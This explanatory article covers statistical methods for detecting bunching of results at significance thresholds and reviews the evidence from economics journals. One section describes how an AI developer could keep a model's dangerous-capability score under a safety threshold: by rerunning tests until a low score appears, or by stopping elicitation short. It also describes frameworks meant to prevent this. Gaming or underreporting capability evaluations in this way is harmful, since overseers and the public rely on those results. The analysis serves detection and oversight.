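# Bunching of reported results at decision thresholds as a sign of strategic testing

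## What is bunching at a threshold, and why would strategic testing cause it?

Bunching is a pile-up of reported results just past a cutoff at which some decision changes. The standard case is a table of results in an economics paper. Suppose an economist estimates that a tutoring programme raises exam marks by 1.97 points, with a standard error (the usual measure of how far chance could have pushed the estimate) of 1 point. The estimate divided by its standard error is the z-statistic, here 1.97. This is just above the 1.96 cutoff for significance at the 5% level, so the result gets a star in a table that marks significance at that level. An estimate of 1.95 points with the same standard error gets no star. The two estimates are practically the same as evidence about tutoring, but readers and journals treat them differently, so an economist who gets 1.95 has a reason to try another analysis.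 If many economists do this, the published record will have too many z-statistics just above 1.96 and too few just below it, and an outsider can count both without seeing anyone's notes.

In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2013) examined 641 articles from three leading economics journals and found that more than half used stars or bold print, which they call "eye-catchers", to mark statistically significant results. They argue that economists have come to accept a result that barely earns a star more readily than one that barely misses.

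### The basic terms

A z-statistic is the number of standard errors between an estimate and zero. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero. A z-statistic of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, while 1.97 corresponds to about 0.049 and 1.95 to about 0.051. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, usually 0.05. Brodeur and colleagues trace this convention to R. A. Fisher in 1925, and economists also use 0.10 and 0.01.

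A decision threshold is a cutoff at which a reported number changes a decision, such as whether a journal publishes a paper, a regulator approves a drug or a company releases a product. The favourable side is where the party reporting the number wants it to fall.

A histogram shows the distribution of a set of results, meaning how often each value occurs. Across thousands of studies, the histogram of z-statistics should be smooth around the threshold of 1.96, because nothing about tutoring, wages or medicine changes at that number. Bunching means that more results fall just on the favourable side of the threshold than a smooth distribution would put there.

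Two habits can push a body of results toward the favourable side:

- Specification search, often called p-hacking, means trying several analyses, samples or runs and choosing which to report by its result. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, list some of the usual moves: ending data collection at a convenient moment, dropping awkward observations, picking the control variables that help.
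- Selective reporting means leaving results unreported because of how they came out. An author who shelves a disappointing study does this, and so does an editor who turns it down.

A test statistic of 1.95 might go unreported (selective reporting), or a researcher might try other specifications until it reaches 1.97 (specification search). Either practice can leave a step in the published record at 1.96, which is one reason a step alone doesn't show that anyone reran an analysis.

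### Why a cutoff rewards one more try

Write $v_s$ for what a significant result is worth to the analyst and $v_i$ for what an insignificant one is worth. In the simplest version of the story, moving from 1.2 to 1.9 gains nothing, and neither does moving from 2.1 to 3.5. Moving from 1.95 to 1.97 gains the whole difference, $v_s - v_i$. One more try costs some amount $c$, and when the data already sit on the analyst's computer $c$ may be a few minutes' work. If $q$ is the chance that the next try crosses the cutoff, trying again pays whenever

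$$q\,(v_s - v_i) > c.$$

Most of the action is in $q$. Successive analyses of the same data tend to give similar answers, so a near miss is much easier to rescue than a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that switching to another defensible specification shifts the z-statistic up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that a single switch gets the analyst past 1.96 is then:

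| Starting z-statistic | Chance that the next try passes |
|---|---|
| 1.95 | 48% |
| 1.80 | 21% |
| 1.50 | 1% |
| 1.00 | less than one in a million |

An analyst whose first test statistic is 2.5 has already passed the 1.96 cutoff and has no reason to switch to another analysis, so analysts put their effort into results that narrowly missed. Half of the successful tries that start at 1.95 land between 1.96 and about 2.09. This creates a shortage of results just below the cutoff and a surplus just above it.

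Brodeur and colleagues make the same argument with traffic lights. Green results clearly pass, red ones clearly fail, and amber ones fall just short of the cutoff. Inflating an amber result can turn it green, whereas inflating a green or red one usually doesn't change its colour, so researchers who inflate their results should leave a shortage of amber results relative to both other colours. Selective reporting alone would not easily produce that pattern if journals never prefer a weaker result to a stronger one. Under that assumption, a result at 1.5 should be at least as likely to be published as one at 0.8, so a dip around 1.5 needs some other explanation.

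McCloskey and Michaillat model a researcher whose tries are unrelated to one another. The researcher draws a fresh sample each time, runs the same test on it and can report the best result so far. Significant results bring a greater reward, and a deadline arrives at a random time. The best strategy is to keep sampling until the first significant result and then stop, so the researcher reports an insignificant result only if the deadline comes first. Adding a cost of research to the model doesn't change this conclusion.

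If each attempt uses a fresh sample, an analyst with a z-statistic of 0.3 has as much reason to continue as one with 1.95, because the old sample has no bearing on the new one. The surplus still collects near the cutoff because large z-statistics are rare. When the true effect is zero, about three quarters of the z-statistics beyond 1.96 in either direction are smaller than 2.5 in magnitude, so most first significant results fall between those values.

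A stricter cutoff doesn't remove the incentive either. McCloskey and Michaillat note that if statisticians raise the cutoff to allow for a given number of tries, researchers can respond with more tries. They calculate a cutoff that accounts for this response and brings the false positive rate back to 5%. For the common two-sided test at the 5% level, it is 2.57 instead of 1.96. But the researcher in their model still stops at the first result that passes, so the jump in reward, and any bunching it causes, would move to 2.57.

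In practice, though, the payoff may not jump so sharply at the threshold. The median article in Brodeur and colleagues' collection reports 58 tests. An economist usually supports one claim with many specifications, and no single coefficient decides whether the paper is published. That should make bunching less pronounced, and where it does, the absence of bunching is weak evidence that nobody searched for a result that passed the threshold.

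Bunching also depends on when researchers stop testing. According to *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025), trying again only when a result misses the cutoff always creates a jump in the distribution at the cutoff. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) reports that this practice is easier to detect than picking the best result from a set.

### Stopping when the evidence reaches the bar

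Results can bunch at a threshold even when every result is published. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model an applicant, such as a drug company, that pays for research and publishes all of it as it comes in, while a regulator decides on approval. Both start with the same belief about how likely the drug is to be good, and both revise it as evidence arrives. The company gains a fixed amount from approval whether the drug is good or bad, so it values evidence only as a means of winning approval. It stops and applies as soon as the shared belief reaches the regulator's bar, and gives up if the belief sinks so low that further research isn't worth the money. Suppose the regulator needs to be 80% sure and the shared belief for a typical drug starts at 40%. If research cost nothing and delay didn't matter, the company would win approval half the time, and one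 approved drug in five would be bad. In a version where the regulator can hold out for more evidence, the bar is higher, and the company stops there and abandons weak drugs sooner.

In the model, evidence arrives continuously, so successful applications end exactly at the threshold. Real evidence arrives in discrete amounts, so a company that checks after every patient would overshoot slightly, and one that checks only after each completed trial could overshoot by a lot, which would spread out the bunching. In both cases the applicant acts strategically, since it looks at the results to decide when to stop, but it deceives nobody. A regulator that can see all the research and knows when the company chose to stop can take both into account, but a reader who sees only the final number can't.

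### When the favourable side is low

In the examples so far, the reporting party wanted a high number, but this depends partly on the scale used. The same starred result is above 1.96 as a z-statistic and below 0.05 as a p-value. The sign of the effect also matters. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) examined negative thresholds, where the significant results are those below −1.96. It looked for a spike on that side and a gap on the other, and found at most weak signs of this pattern. A factory wants a low reading more directly, because it has to keep its emissions under a legal limit.

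Tests of artificial intelligence for dangerous abilities belong with the factory. Before releasing a new model, a developer may test whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Many developers have committed themselves to capability thresholds: levels of dangerous ability at which they will add safeguards or limit release. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

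A capability threshold is usually described in words, while a test produces a score. One way to connect the two is a rule-out test, on which a score below a stated bar counts as evidence that the model has not reached the threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, has them publish scores below which they "feel confident" that the model lacks the hazardous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests in advance, and if a model stays under them, an internal advisory group may conclude that no further action is necessary.

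This creates the same jump in payoff, but in the opposite direction. A developer whose model scores below the bar may be able to proceed as planned, while one whose model scores above it may have to build safeguards before release or, at OpenAI's higher "Critical" level, halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026 hurt it competitively. A developer that thinks only about its release date would therefore rather score 49 than 51 against a bar of 50.

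Developers don't always act on that preference, and the step is not always steep. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical ability in its Astra model, and in September it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. OpenAI's framework also bases the final decision on a judgment of all the evidence, so any one score matters less. Developers can also reuse safeguards they have already built. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI released a later Critical model, Terra, with the protections it had built for Astra. The incentive to stay below the threshold is therefore probably strongest for the first model that would cross it.

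A developer that does want the low score has at least two ways to get it. One is to run the test again. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, and the model succeeds 52% of the time in the long run. If the tasks are independent, the score will fall below 50 by chance in about three runs out of ten. A developer that runs the test up to three times, stopping at the first score below 50, gets the result it wants about two times in three.

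The other way goes through elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, sampling and training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A tester might get 35 with a plain prompt, 43 after adding software tools and 48 after giving the model more attempts at each task. Another round of improvements would probably go over 50. Stopping at 48 involves no discarded run, and it is also the cheaper choice, whereas the economist at 1.95 at least has to do some extra work to get a star. (A tester who had stopped at 35 would also be under the bar, but too far under it to add to any pile-up.)

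METR's template is meant to prevent this. It requires a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability to show that the model still fails after a serious effort to make it succeed, like the effort a malicious actor with full access to the model might make. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

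## How is a pile-up of results measured?

To find bunching, an analyst needs an idea of what the histogram would look like without it. The methods below differ mainly in where that idea comes from. The simplest assumes that honest results are about equally common just above and just below the threshold. The most demanding uses the full set of histogram shapes that honest reporting could produce.

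Each method has a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst keeps unless the data make it implausible. Here the claim is some version of "nobody searched for results or withheld them". The analyst calculates a number from the histogram, works out how large it could get by chance if the claim were true, and rejects the claim if the observed number is larger. A test's power is the probability that it rejects when there really was something to find. (Confusingly, such a test has a p-value of its own, separate from the p-values in the studies under examination.)

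### Comparing two narrow bands

Gerber and Malhotra (2008), in *Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?*, used a caliper test on two leading political science journals. The analyst picks a band width $b$, counts the results within $b$ below the threshold ($N_L$) and within $b$ above it ($N_U$), and ignores everything else. As Replicability Index's *Publication Bias* explains, the test assumes that honest results are spread continuously and about symmetrically close to the threshold. Each result in the two bands is then like a coin toss, and the p-value is the chance of getting at least $N_U$ heads:

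$$p = \Pr(X \ge N_U), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}\left(N_L + N_U,\ \tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose 100 z-statistics lie between 1.76 and 2.16, and 62 of them are above 1.96. A fair coin gives 62 or more heads in 100 tosses about 1% of the time, so at the usual 5% level the analyst rejects the null hypothesis that results are equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. If only 10 results lie in this range and 7 are above 1.96, the split is more lopsided, but a fair coin gives 7 or more heads in 10 tosses 17% of the time, so the analyst can't reject the null hypothesis. When the favourable results are those below the threshold, the analyst counts those instead.

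Results needn't split evenly around the threshold even when no one has searched for significance. Kudrin (2023), in *Theoretical Contributions to Meta-Analysis for Research Transparency*, considers a field in which some studies test nonexistent effects and the rest test real ones whose z-statistics average 2.5. The histogram for the real effects peaks near 2.5, so it is still rising at 1.96. If every study tests a real effect, about 53% of the results within 0.2 of the threshold fall above it without any searching. About 686 of 5,000 results fall within that range, and a caliper test at the 5% level then falsely rejects more than a third of the time. Kudrin proves that for some distributions produced without searching, a false rejection becomes almost certain as the number of results grows.

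A falling histogram causes the opposite error, in which the analyst misses searching that did occur. If none of the effects is real, only about 40% of honest results within 0.2 of 1.96 lie above 1.96. Searching would have to raise that share above one half before the analyst had much chance of detecting it.

Narrower bands help, because any smooth curve is nearly flat over a short enough stretch. With bands 0.05 wide, the share above the threshold in Kudrin's field of real effects is less than 51%. But only about 170 of the 5,000 results are left to count.

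Kudrin replaces the even split with the largest gap that honest reporting could produce. For bands 0.2 wide, this gap occurs when every true effect gives an average z-statistic of about 2.96. The upper band then holds more results than the lower one by about 1% of the whole collection, or 48 results in 5,000. His robust caliper test rejects only when the observed gap exceeds this by more than chance allows. It guards against false alarms in honest fields, whatever their mix of true effects, but it will miss a good deal of searching in fields far from the worst case.

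The coin-toss calculation also assumes that results are independent, but one article may report dozens of related tests. Analysts can correct for this by treating each article as a cluster. The slope of the distribution is the more basic problem, and *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* excludes caliper tests from its comparisons for that reason.

### Testing for a jump

A density-discontinuity test allows the histogram to slope. Its null hypothesis is only that the density $f$, the height of an idealised histogram with very thin bars, approaches the same value from both sides of the threshold $t$:

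$$\lim_{x \uparrow t} f(x) = \lim_{x \downarrow t} f(x).$$

*Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2021) shows that, without p-hacking, p-values have a continuous distribution for most commonly used tests, whatever the true effects are. A jump at 0.05 therefore needs an explanation. Kudrin's example of a field with a humped distribution passes a check for such a jump, because its curve rises continuously through 1.96, the test statistic that corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.05.

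The height of a curve is hard to estimate at its edge. Analysts usually smooth a histogram by averaging over a small window around each point. At the threshold, that window would mix the two sides, and if the analyst uses only one side, half of the window is empty and the estimate is too low. Justin McCrary's 2008 method sorts the results into thin bins, fits a straight line to the bin heights on each side, and compares the heights of the two lines at the threshold. He designed it for a related problem, checking whether people had manipulated a score that decided how they would be treated. Matias Cattaneo, Michael Jansson and Xinwei Ma avoid bins by fitting a curve to the running total of results on each side and taking its slope at the threshold as the density there. Both methods calculate the test statistic by dividing the gap between the two estimates by its standard error.

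All of the useful information comes from results close to the threshold, so the test needs a large collection of results. It is also sensitive to rounding. A reported estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a test statistic of exactly 2, even if the unrounded numbers would have given 1.7 or 2.4. Elliott and colleagues examined p-values that other researchers had extracted by computer from biomedical articles. They found that rounding had created large jumps, and that adding random digits to undo the rounding did not fully remove them. The test can also miss cases where researchers pick the best of several results, because this need not produce a jump.

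### Estimating the excess

A jump test doesn't directly measure how many results are out of place. Economists who study taxes, Emmanuel Saez and Henrik Kleven among them, have a method that does. Suppose the tax rate rises at an income of $50,000, which gives people a reason to report slightly less than that. The economist counts taxpayers in narrow income bins, sets aside the bins near $50,000, fits a smooth curve to the others and reads off how many taxpayers the curve predicts for the bins set aside. The excess mass is the difference between the observed counts $c_j$ and the predicted counts $\hat c_j$, summed over the bins $W$ on the favourable side:

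$$\hat B = \sum_{j \in W} (c_j - \hat c_j).$$

The null hypothesis is that the excess is zero. An economist can judge the role of chance by resampling the data many times and repeating the whole calculation each time.

The same steps work for z-statistics. Here is an invented example:

| z-statistic | Curve predicts | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 to 1.76 | 52 | 45 | −7 |
| 1.76 to 1.96 | 48 | 30 | −18 |
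| 1.96 to 2.16 | 44 | 65 | +21 |
| 2.16 to 2.36 | 41 | 45 | +4 |

The count above the threshold exceeds the curve's prediction by 25 results, or 29%. This excess mass equals the shortfall below the threshold, as one would expect if researchers had pushed weak results across it. If researchers instead shelve near misses, results go missing just below the threshold without a matching excess above it. If they shelve half of all their insignificant results, however weak, every count below the threshold halves and no smooth curve will fit both sides well.

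The estimated excess depends on the predicted counts, which the analyst can't check because the bins needed for the check are the ones that may be distorted. A more flexible curve or a wider gap can change the estimate. In their work on economics journals, Brodeur and colleagues compared the whole t-curve (the distribution of reported t- or z-statistics) with a reference distribution meant to represent unselected results. This avoids fitting a curve to data that may be distorted, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well the reference represents unselected results.

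Kudrin makes a more cautious estimate that doesn't need a reference for comparison. If the gap between the two caliper bands is larger than any field could produce without selection, he can calculate the smallest share of results that selection must have affected. The true share may be much larger.

### The shape of an honest p-curve

For p-values, an analyst can do without both the even split and the fitted curve, because theory limits the shapes they can take. The p-curve is the distribution of reported p-values across many studies. Elliott and colleagues treat it as a mixture. Each study has a true effect $h$, measured in standard errors, and effects vary across studies according to some unknown distribution $\Pi$. Take a one-sided test, which counts only positive estimates as evidence for an effect. A study with true effect $h$ produces z-statistics scattered around $h$ with a standard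 deviation of 1. Write $c(p)$ for the z-statistic that corresponds to a p-value of $p$, so that $c(0.05)$ is 1.64. The density of p-values at $p$ is then the density of z-statistics at $c(p)$ divided by what it would be if the effect were zero. This simplifies to $e^{h c(p) - h^2/2}$, and the p-curve is the average over all studies:

$$g(p) = \int e^{\,h\,c(p) - h^2/2}\, d\Pi(h).$$

A few values show how it behaves. The last column gives the largest value that any true effect could produce.

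| p-value | No effect | $h = 1$ | $h = 2$ | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 6.2 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The values in the columns for single effects never rise from top to bottom. A larger p-value means a smaller $c(p)$, and since $h$ is zero or positive, the exponent can only shrink or stay the same. An average of curves that never rise can't rise either, so the p-curve from honest testing is non-increasing whatever mix of effects researchers study. The z-statistics in Kudrin's example do pile up near 2.5, but the p-curve still declines steadily because converting to p-values divides the density of the z-statistics by the no-effect density, which falls quickly in that region.

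For t-tests, the curve must also be completely monotone, which means that its derivatives alternate in sign. It falls at a decreasing rate, and the signs keep alternating through every higher derivative. For one-sided tests, this holds for p-values up to one half. Averaging preserves these signs too.

At any given p-value, the exponent is largest when $h$ equals $c(p)$, so the p-curve also can't be higher than $e^{c(p)^2/2}$, which is 3.9 at a p-value of 0.05. If all the reporting is honest, no more than about 4% of one-sided results can have p-values between 0.045 and 0.055.

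Elliott and colleagues turn these limits into tests. The analyst sorts p-values below 0.15 into bins, finds the bin shares within the limits that are closest to the observed shares, and measures the distance between the two, allowing for chance. If the distance is too large, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis that nobody searched or withheld results. Older tests use less of the curve. One, a binomial test, splits the p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 at the midpoint and rejects the null if too many lie in the upper half.

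A chapter of Kudrin's dissertation, written with Elliott and Wüthrich, compares the power of these tests in simulation. In one set-up, each simulated literature starts from 5,000 results with no real effects behind them. Half come from researchers who do a stop-at-first-pass search: when their p-value is above 0.05, they go on to regressions with other sets of control variables until a result passes or they run out of options. With each test set to a 5% false-rejection rate, this is how often it rejected:

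| Test | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Upper bounds only | 7% |
| Binomial test just below 0.05 | 8% |
| Jump at 0.05 | 23% |
| Non-increasing bins | 57% |
| Shape and upper bounds together | 70% |

The ranking of the tests depends on how researchers search for significant results. When they changed only how they calculated their standard errors, each new try barely moved the p-value, so results collected just below 0.05. In that case, the binomial test rejected 27% of the time and the combined test 17%. Withholding results affects rejection rates even more. When insignificant results were ten times less likely to be published, the jump test's rejection rate in the control-variable example rose from 23% to over 99%.

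Upper bounds perform poorly in that table, but they can detect a search that leaves the p-curve falling smoothly. Suppose researchers run five independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist and report the smallest p-value. The resulting curve has no hump or jump, but its height at 0.10 is about 3.3, well over the limit of 2.3. Tests on the same data are rarely close to independent, though, and the violation can then be too small to detect.

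The theory has exceptions. A p-curve can rise even without p-hacking if researchers use one-sided tests and many true effects run opposite to the direction tested. Some tests of several coefficients at once give p-curves that never rise but aren't completely monotone. Rounding can violate all of the theory's restrictions.

### Testing for evidential value

"P-curve" is also the name of a method that psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons published in 2014. Its main test is instead used to check whether a set of significant results has "evidential value", meaning that some real effect lies behind it.

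P-curve analysis uses only p-values below 0.05. The null hypothesis is that these are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, as they should be if every true effect is zero and nobody has searched for significant results. Real effects produce more p-values near 0.01 than near 0.04, which is called right skew. To test for this skew, the analyst divides each p-value by 0.05, converts the result to a z-statistic and combines the z-statistics into one. A later version of the method adds a second test on the "half p-curve", the p-values below 0.025, because a determined searcher may get p-values well below 0.05. Data Colada, the blog run by the method's creators, gives a combined rule under which a set of studies has evidential value if the half p-curve is right-skewed at the 5% level, or if the half and full curves are both right-skewed at the 10% level.

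If four studies each report a p-value of 0.01, the full-curve test gives 0.046, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. But the half-curve test gives 0.31, so the four studies don't qualify under the combined rule.

A set of studies can pass this test and still contain a great deal of searching, since real effects and p-hacking often occur together. It can also pass when there are no real effects. The 2026 version of *When is p-hacking detectable?* cites earlier work by Ulrich and Miller showing that researchers who report their most significant test can produce false positives on some tests for evidential value. In the five-test example, p-values near zero are about 23% more common than p-values near 0.05, so a large enough collection will look right-skewed even without real effects.

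Simonsohn and his co-authors also have a version that tests for p-hacking by looking for left skew, where p-values cluster towards 0.05. The same 2026 paper evaluates this test in a simulation that redraws 1,500 medical trials at a time from a pool of 3,282 real ones and changes which outcome some of them report. In one variant, those trials report their most significant outcome; in the other, they switch outcomes only if the main one is insignificant. The left-skew test had no meaningful power against either. This is not very surprising, since a modest cluster near 0.05 has to outweigh all the very small p-values that real effects produce.

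### Finding the nearest honest curve

Each of the methods so far checks for one or a few symptoms. The paper's own projection test instead measures how far the observed t-curve is from the closest t-curve that honest reporting could have produced.

An honest t-statistic is a true effect plus random noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The honest t-curve is therefore the distribution of true effects after blurring by that noise:

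$$f(t) = \int \varphi(t - h)\, d\Pi(h),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The null hypothesis is that some distribution of true effects $\Pi$, any at all, would give the observed curve. Blurring removes fine detail, so an honest curve can't have a jump or a very sharp peak. It also can't be narrower than the noise. Suppose there is no real effect and each researcher reports the largest of eight independent t-statistics. The resulting curve is smooth and looks harmless, but its variance is 0.37, and no honest curve has a variance below 1.

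To calculate the distance, the analyst first adds a copy of every t-statistic with its sign flipped, because articles are inconsistent about signs. The core of the calculation is then

$$d = \min_{\Pi} \sqrt{\int \left( f_{\text{obs}}(t) - \int \varphi(t-h)\, d\Pi(h) \right)^2 \varphi(t - 1.96)\, dt}.$$

The last factor gives the most weight to differences near 1.96, where searching is most likely to show. In practice, a computer summarises the observed curve in 41 numbers, giving less weight to those that describe its finest detail. It then tries mixtures of about 3,000 possible true effects to find the mixture that fits best.

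Even results from honest testing will be some distance from the nearest curve that honest testing could produce, just by chance. To estimate how far, the analyst resamples whole articles at random many times and recalculates the distance each time. The analyst resamples articles rather than single results because tests in the same article are related.

The paper proves a limit on how far rounding alone can move an honest curve. The analyst subtracts what chance could explain from the distance and rejects only if the remainder is above this limit, which is usually tiny. In a collection of results with coefficients reported to one decimal place and standard errors of 0.50, each t-statistic is uncertain by about 0.2, and the limit is roughly 0.00001. The analyst drops any result whose t-statistic is uncertain by more than 0.5.

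This test will detect every distortion that has no honest explanation if it has enough data, a guarantee the other methods lack. In the medical-trial simulation, it was the only one of eight tests that had meaningful power while keeping false rejections under control. However, the test's inventor made this comparison and left out newer tests by Kudrin that the paper recommends trying.

Detecting selection may take a lot of data. When true effects vary over a continuous range, a small amount of selection looks almost exactly like a slightly different mix of effects. The paper shows that if the share of researchers who search is on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of results, no valid test can detect the searching more often than it would falsely reject honest results. For 10,000 results, that share is around 1%. More data won't help detect some larger distortions, because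 honest reporting could produce the same distribution of results.

The result also depends on where one looks for a pile-up. Without the extra weight near 1.96, the test no longer rejected the null hypothesis for two of the four kinds of economics study that the paper covered.

The projection test also assumes that the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If many researchers calculate their standard errors wrongly, the t-curve may have a shape that should be impossible without selection, even though nobody selected results. The p-curve restrictions for t-tests rest on the same assumption. A factory's emissions reading isn't measured in standard errors, so an analyst would have to know how much each reading varies by chance and convert it before using either method. Comparing bands, testing for a jump and estimating excess mass all work on the raw numbers.

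## What have these checks found in economics?

Economists have mostly applied these checks to their own journals and found more results just past the significance thresholds than they would expect from honest reporting. Much of the later debate is about whether rounding, or a natural mix of weak and strong effects, could explain the excess, and whether authors or editors are responsible.

### Three leading journals, 2005 to 2011

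For their 2013 paper, Brodeur and colleagues collected 50,078 tests from the *American Economic Review*, the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They kept the tests that authors discussed in the text and left out control variables and placebo tests (checks for effects that shouldn't exist). About 27,000 were significant at the 5% level.

The histogram of z-statistics has two peaks. Very weak results are common, then the counts fall to a low point around 1.5 and rise to a second peak around 2. The missing results lie mainly between 1.2 and 1.65, some way below 1.96. But 1.65 is the threshold for significance at the 10% level, which economists often treat as the first hurdle, so an author with a z-statistic of 1.5 benefits from raising it to 1.7 even if it stays below 1.96.

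Brodeur and colleagues estimated how many results authors had inflated. They first attributed as much of the distribution's shape as possible to selective reporting, assuming only that journals never prefer a weaker result to a stronger one. The remainder, their estimate of inflated results, was between 10% and 20% of the results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.0001. This isn't the share of false findings, since an author can also inflate the estimate of a real effect.

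The pattern was weaker in articles by older and tenured researchers, in articles with a theoretical model, and in those using laboratory experiments or randomised trials. It was also weaker in articles that didn't mark significant results with stars. Brodeur and colleagues warn against reading too much into this last difference, because authors may drop the stars when their results are so strong or so weak that stars would add nothing.

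### Differences between research methods

Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, looked more closely at how bunching varies with the type of study. They collected 21,740 tests of main hypotheses from 684 articles, published in 25 economics journals in 2015 and 2018. Each article used at least one of four methods for estimating cause and effect:

- A randomised controlled trial assigns people to a treatment by chance.
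- Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group.
- Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the exam mark that wins a scholarship.
- Instrumental variables rely on an outside factor that pushes people toward a treatment but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Distance to the nearest college might serve this purpose in a study of education and earnings.

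The last column of this table compares the number of significant and insignificant results with z-statistics between 1.76 and 2.16:

| Method | Average tests per article | Significant results compared with insignificant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variables | 18 | 18% more |
| Difference-in-differences | 24 | 25% more |
| Regression discontinuity | 37 | 3% more |
| Randomised trials | 52 | fewer |

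*Methods Matter* concludes that instrumental variables are a bigger problem than difference-in-differences, even though difference-in-differences has the largest surplus here. When the comparison allowed for differences between fields and journals, the gap between difference-in-differences and randomised trials shrank and was no longer statistically significant, while the gap for instrumental variables remained. The paper also estimates that about 16% of the insignificant instrumental-variable results are missing and appear as significant ones instead, compared with 1.5% for randomised trials.

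An 18% surplus means that 54 of every 100 results in the band are above 1.96. If every study in a field tested a real effect and the z-statistics averaged 2.5, about 53 of every 100 would be above 1.96 even with honest reporting, so the surplus is weaker evidence of strategic testing than it sounds. The histograms for instrumental variables and difference-in-differences both rise between 1.5 and 2, while those for the other two methods mostly fall, so some of the gap between methods could come from differences in the effects that economists study with them.

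Other evidence from the same articles is harder to explain this way. An economist who uses an instrumental variable first has to show that the instrument pushes people toward the treatment. The usual measure is an F-statistic, which by convention should be above 10. Brodeur and colleagues found a sizable surplus of F-statistics just over 10. They also found that studies with weaker instruments had more main results around the significance thresholds. The paper cites Young, who examined 1,359 instrumental-variable regressions from 31 studies and found that more than half of the significant results depended on one or two outlying observations or clusters, so a researcher may be able to change a result by dropping only a few data points.

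*Methods Matter* found no less bunching in the five most prestigious journals than in the other twenty. It also found no improvement when it compared the new data with articles from 2005 to 2011.

### The dispute over rounding

Dividing a heavily rounded coefficient by a heavily rounded standard error often gives exactly 2, just above the significance threshold of 1.96. In a 2022 comment on *Methods Matter*, Kranz and Pütz recommended leaving out results with heavily rounded standard errors. Their rule drops a result if the significant digits of its standard error form a whole number below 37. For example, it drops results with standard errors of 0.02 or 0.036 but keeps those with 0.037.

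Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, used this rule to check their own results and made it stricter, so that it also dealt with rounding near the 10% threshold. In their data, 232 of the 20,206 results from manuscripts at one journal had a calculated z-statistic of exactly 2. A simple count would treat all 232 as significant at the 5% level, but 61 of them had only one star in the manuscripts, which usually means that a result is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The researchers who reported these results had the unrounded numbers, so about a quarter of the results at 2 were probably below 1.96 before rounding.

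The alternative, which Brodeur and his co-authors had used since 2013, is to replace each rounded number with a random value that would round to it. This keeps all the data but blurs any pattern near the threshold, including real bunching. The Kranz–Pütz rule avoids the blurring, but it would discard 36.6% of the results in the part of the *Methods Matter* data that *When is p-hacking detectable?* reanalyses.

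### Fast and slow searching

Uri Simonsohn, a psychologist who helped develop p-curve analysis and had reviewed *Methods Matter* for the journal, raised an objection that would apply even if the numbers were unrounded. In *p-hacking fast and slow* (2020), he accepted that uneven counts around a threshold are a sign of selective reporting, but denied that a literature with more uneven counts is therefore less trustworthy.

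Simonsohn's argument depends on how far the p-value moves between one attempt and the next. Suppose an economist has 25,000 observations and a p-value of 0.09. Dropping 57 observations will probably change the p-value only slightly, so if the economist keeps making such changes until it crosses 0.05, it will probably land just below. Suppose another economist runs a field experiment on 14 ways of nudging people to vacuum their couches. Each pair of nudges gives a nearly separate test, so the p-value can go from 0.72 for one pair to 0.001 for another. Simonsohn calls the first case slow p-hacking and the second fast p-hacking. He simulated both, setting each to raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 30%, and found that only slow p-hacking caused bunching.

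If experimenters search fast and other economists search slowly, randomised trials could show little bunching in *Methods Matter* without being more reliable. Simonsohn suspects this is so but calls it an open empirical question.

Whether a check detects fast searching also depends on when researchers stop. Suppose there is no real effect and a researcher can run up to seven unrelated tests, which gives a 30% chance of at least one significant result. If she runs all seven and reports the smallest p-value, the distribution falls smoothly through 0.05, so the counts just below and just above it will be nearly equal. If she instead stops at the first significant result, and reports the last test when none is significant, p-values will be about eight times as common just below 0.05 as just above it. Simonsohn's objection is therefore strongest for researchers who pick the best of several results.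 This is easy to do in a field experiment with many outcomes and subgroups, because all the results are available at once.

Simonsohn sent a draft to Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes, who wrote *Methods Matter*. They gave several reasons to doubt that randomised trials involve more fast searching. Trials have larger teams, so more people would notice it. Researchers often register trials in advance and have to report to funders, and a trial is too expensive to run and then quietly shelve. Simonsohn wrote that these arguments gave him pause, but he replied that nobody knows how much fast and slow searching goes on under each method, and that comparing bunching across methods only works if the mix is the same for all of them.

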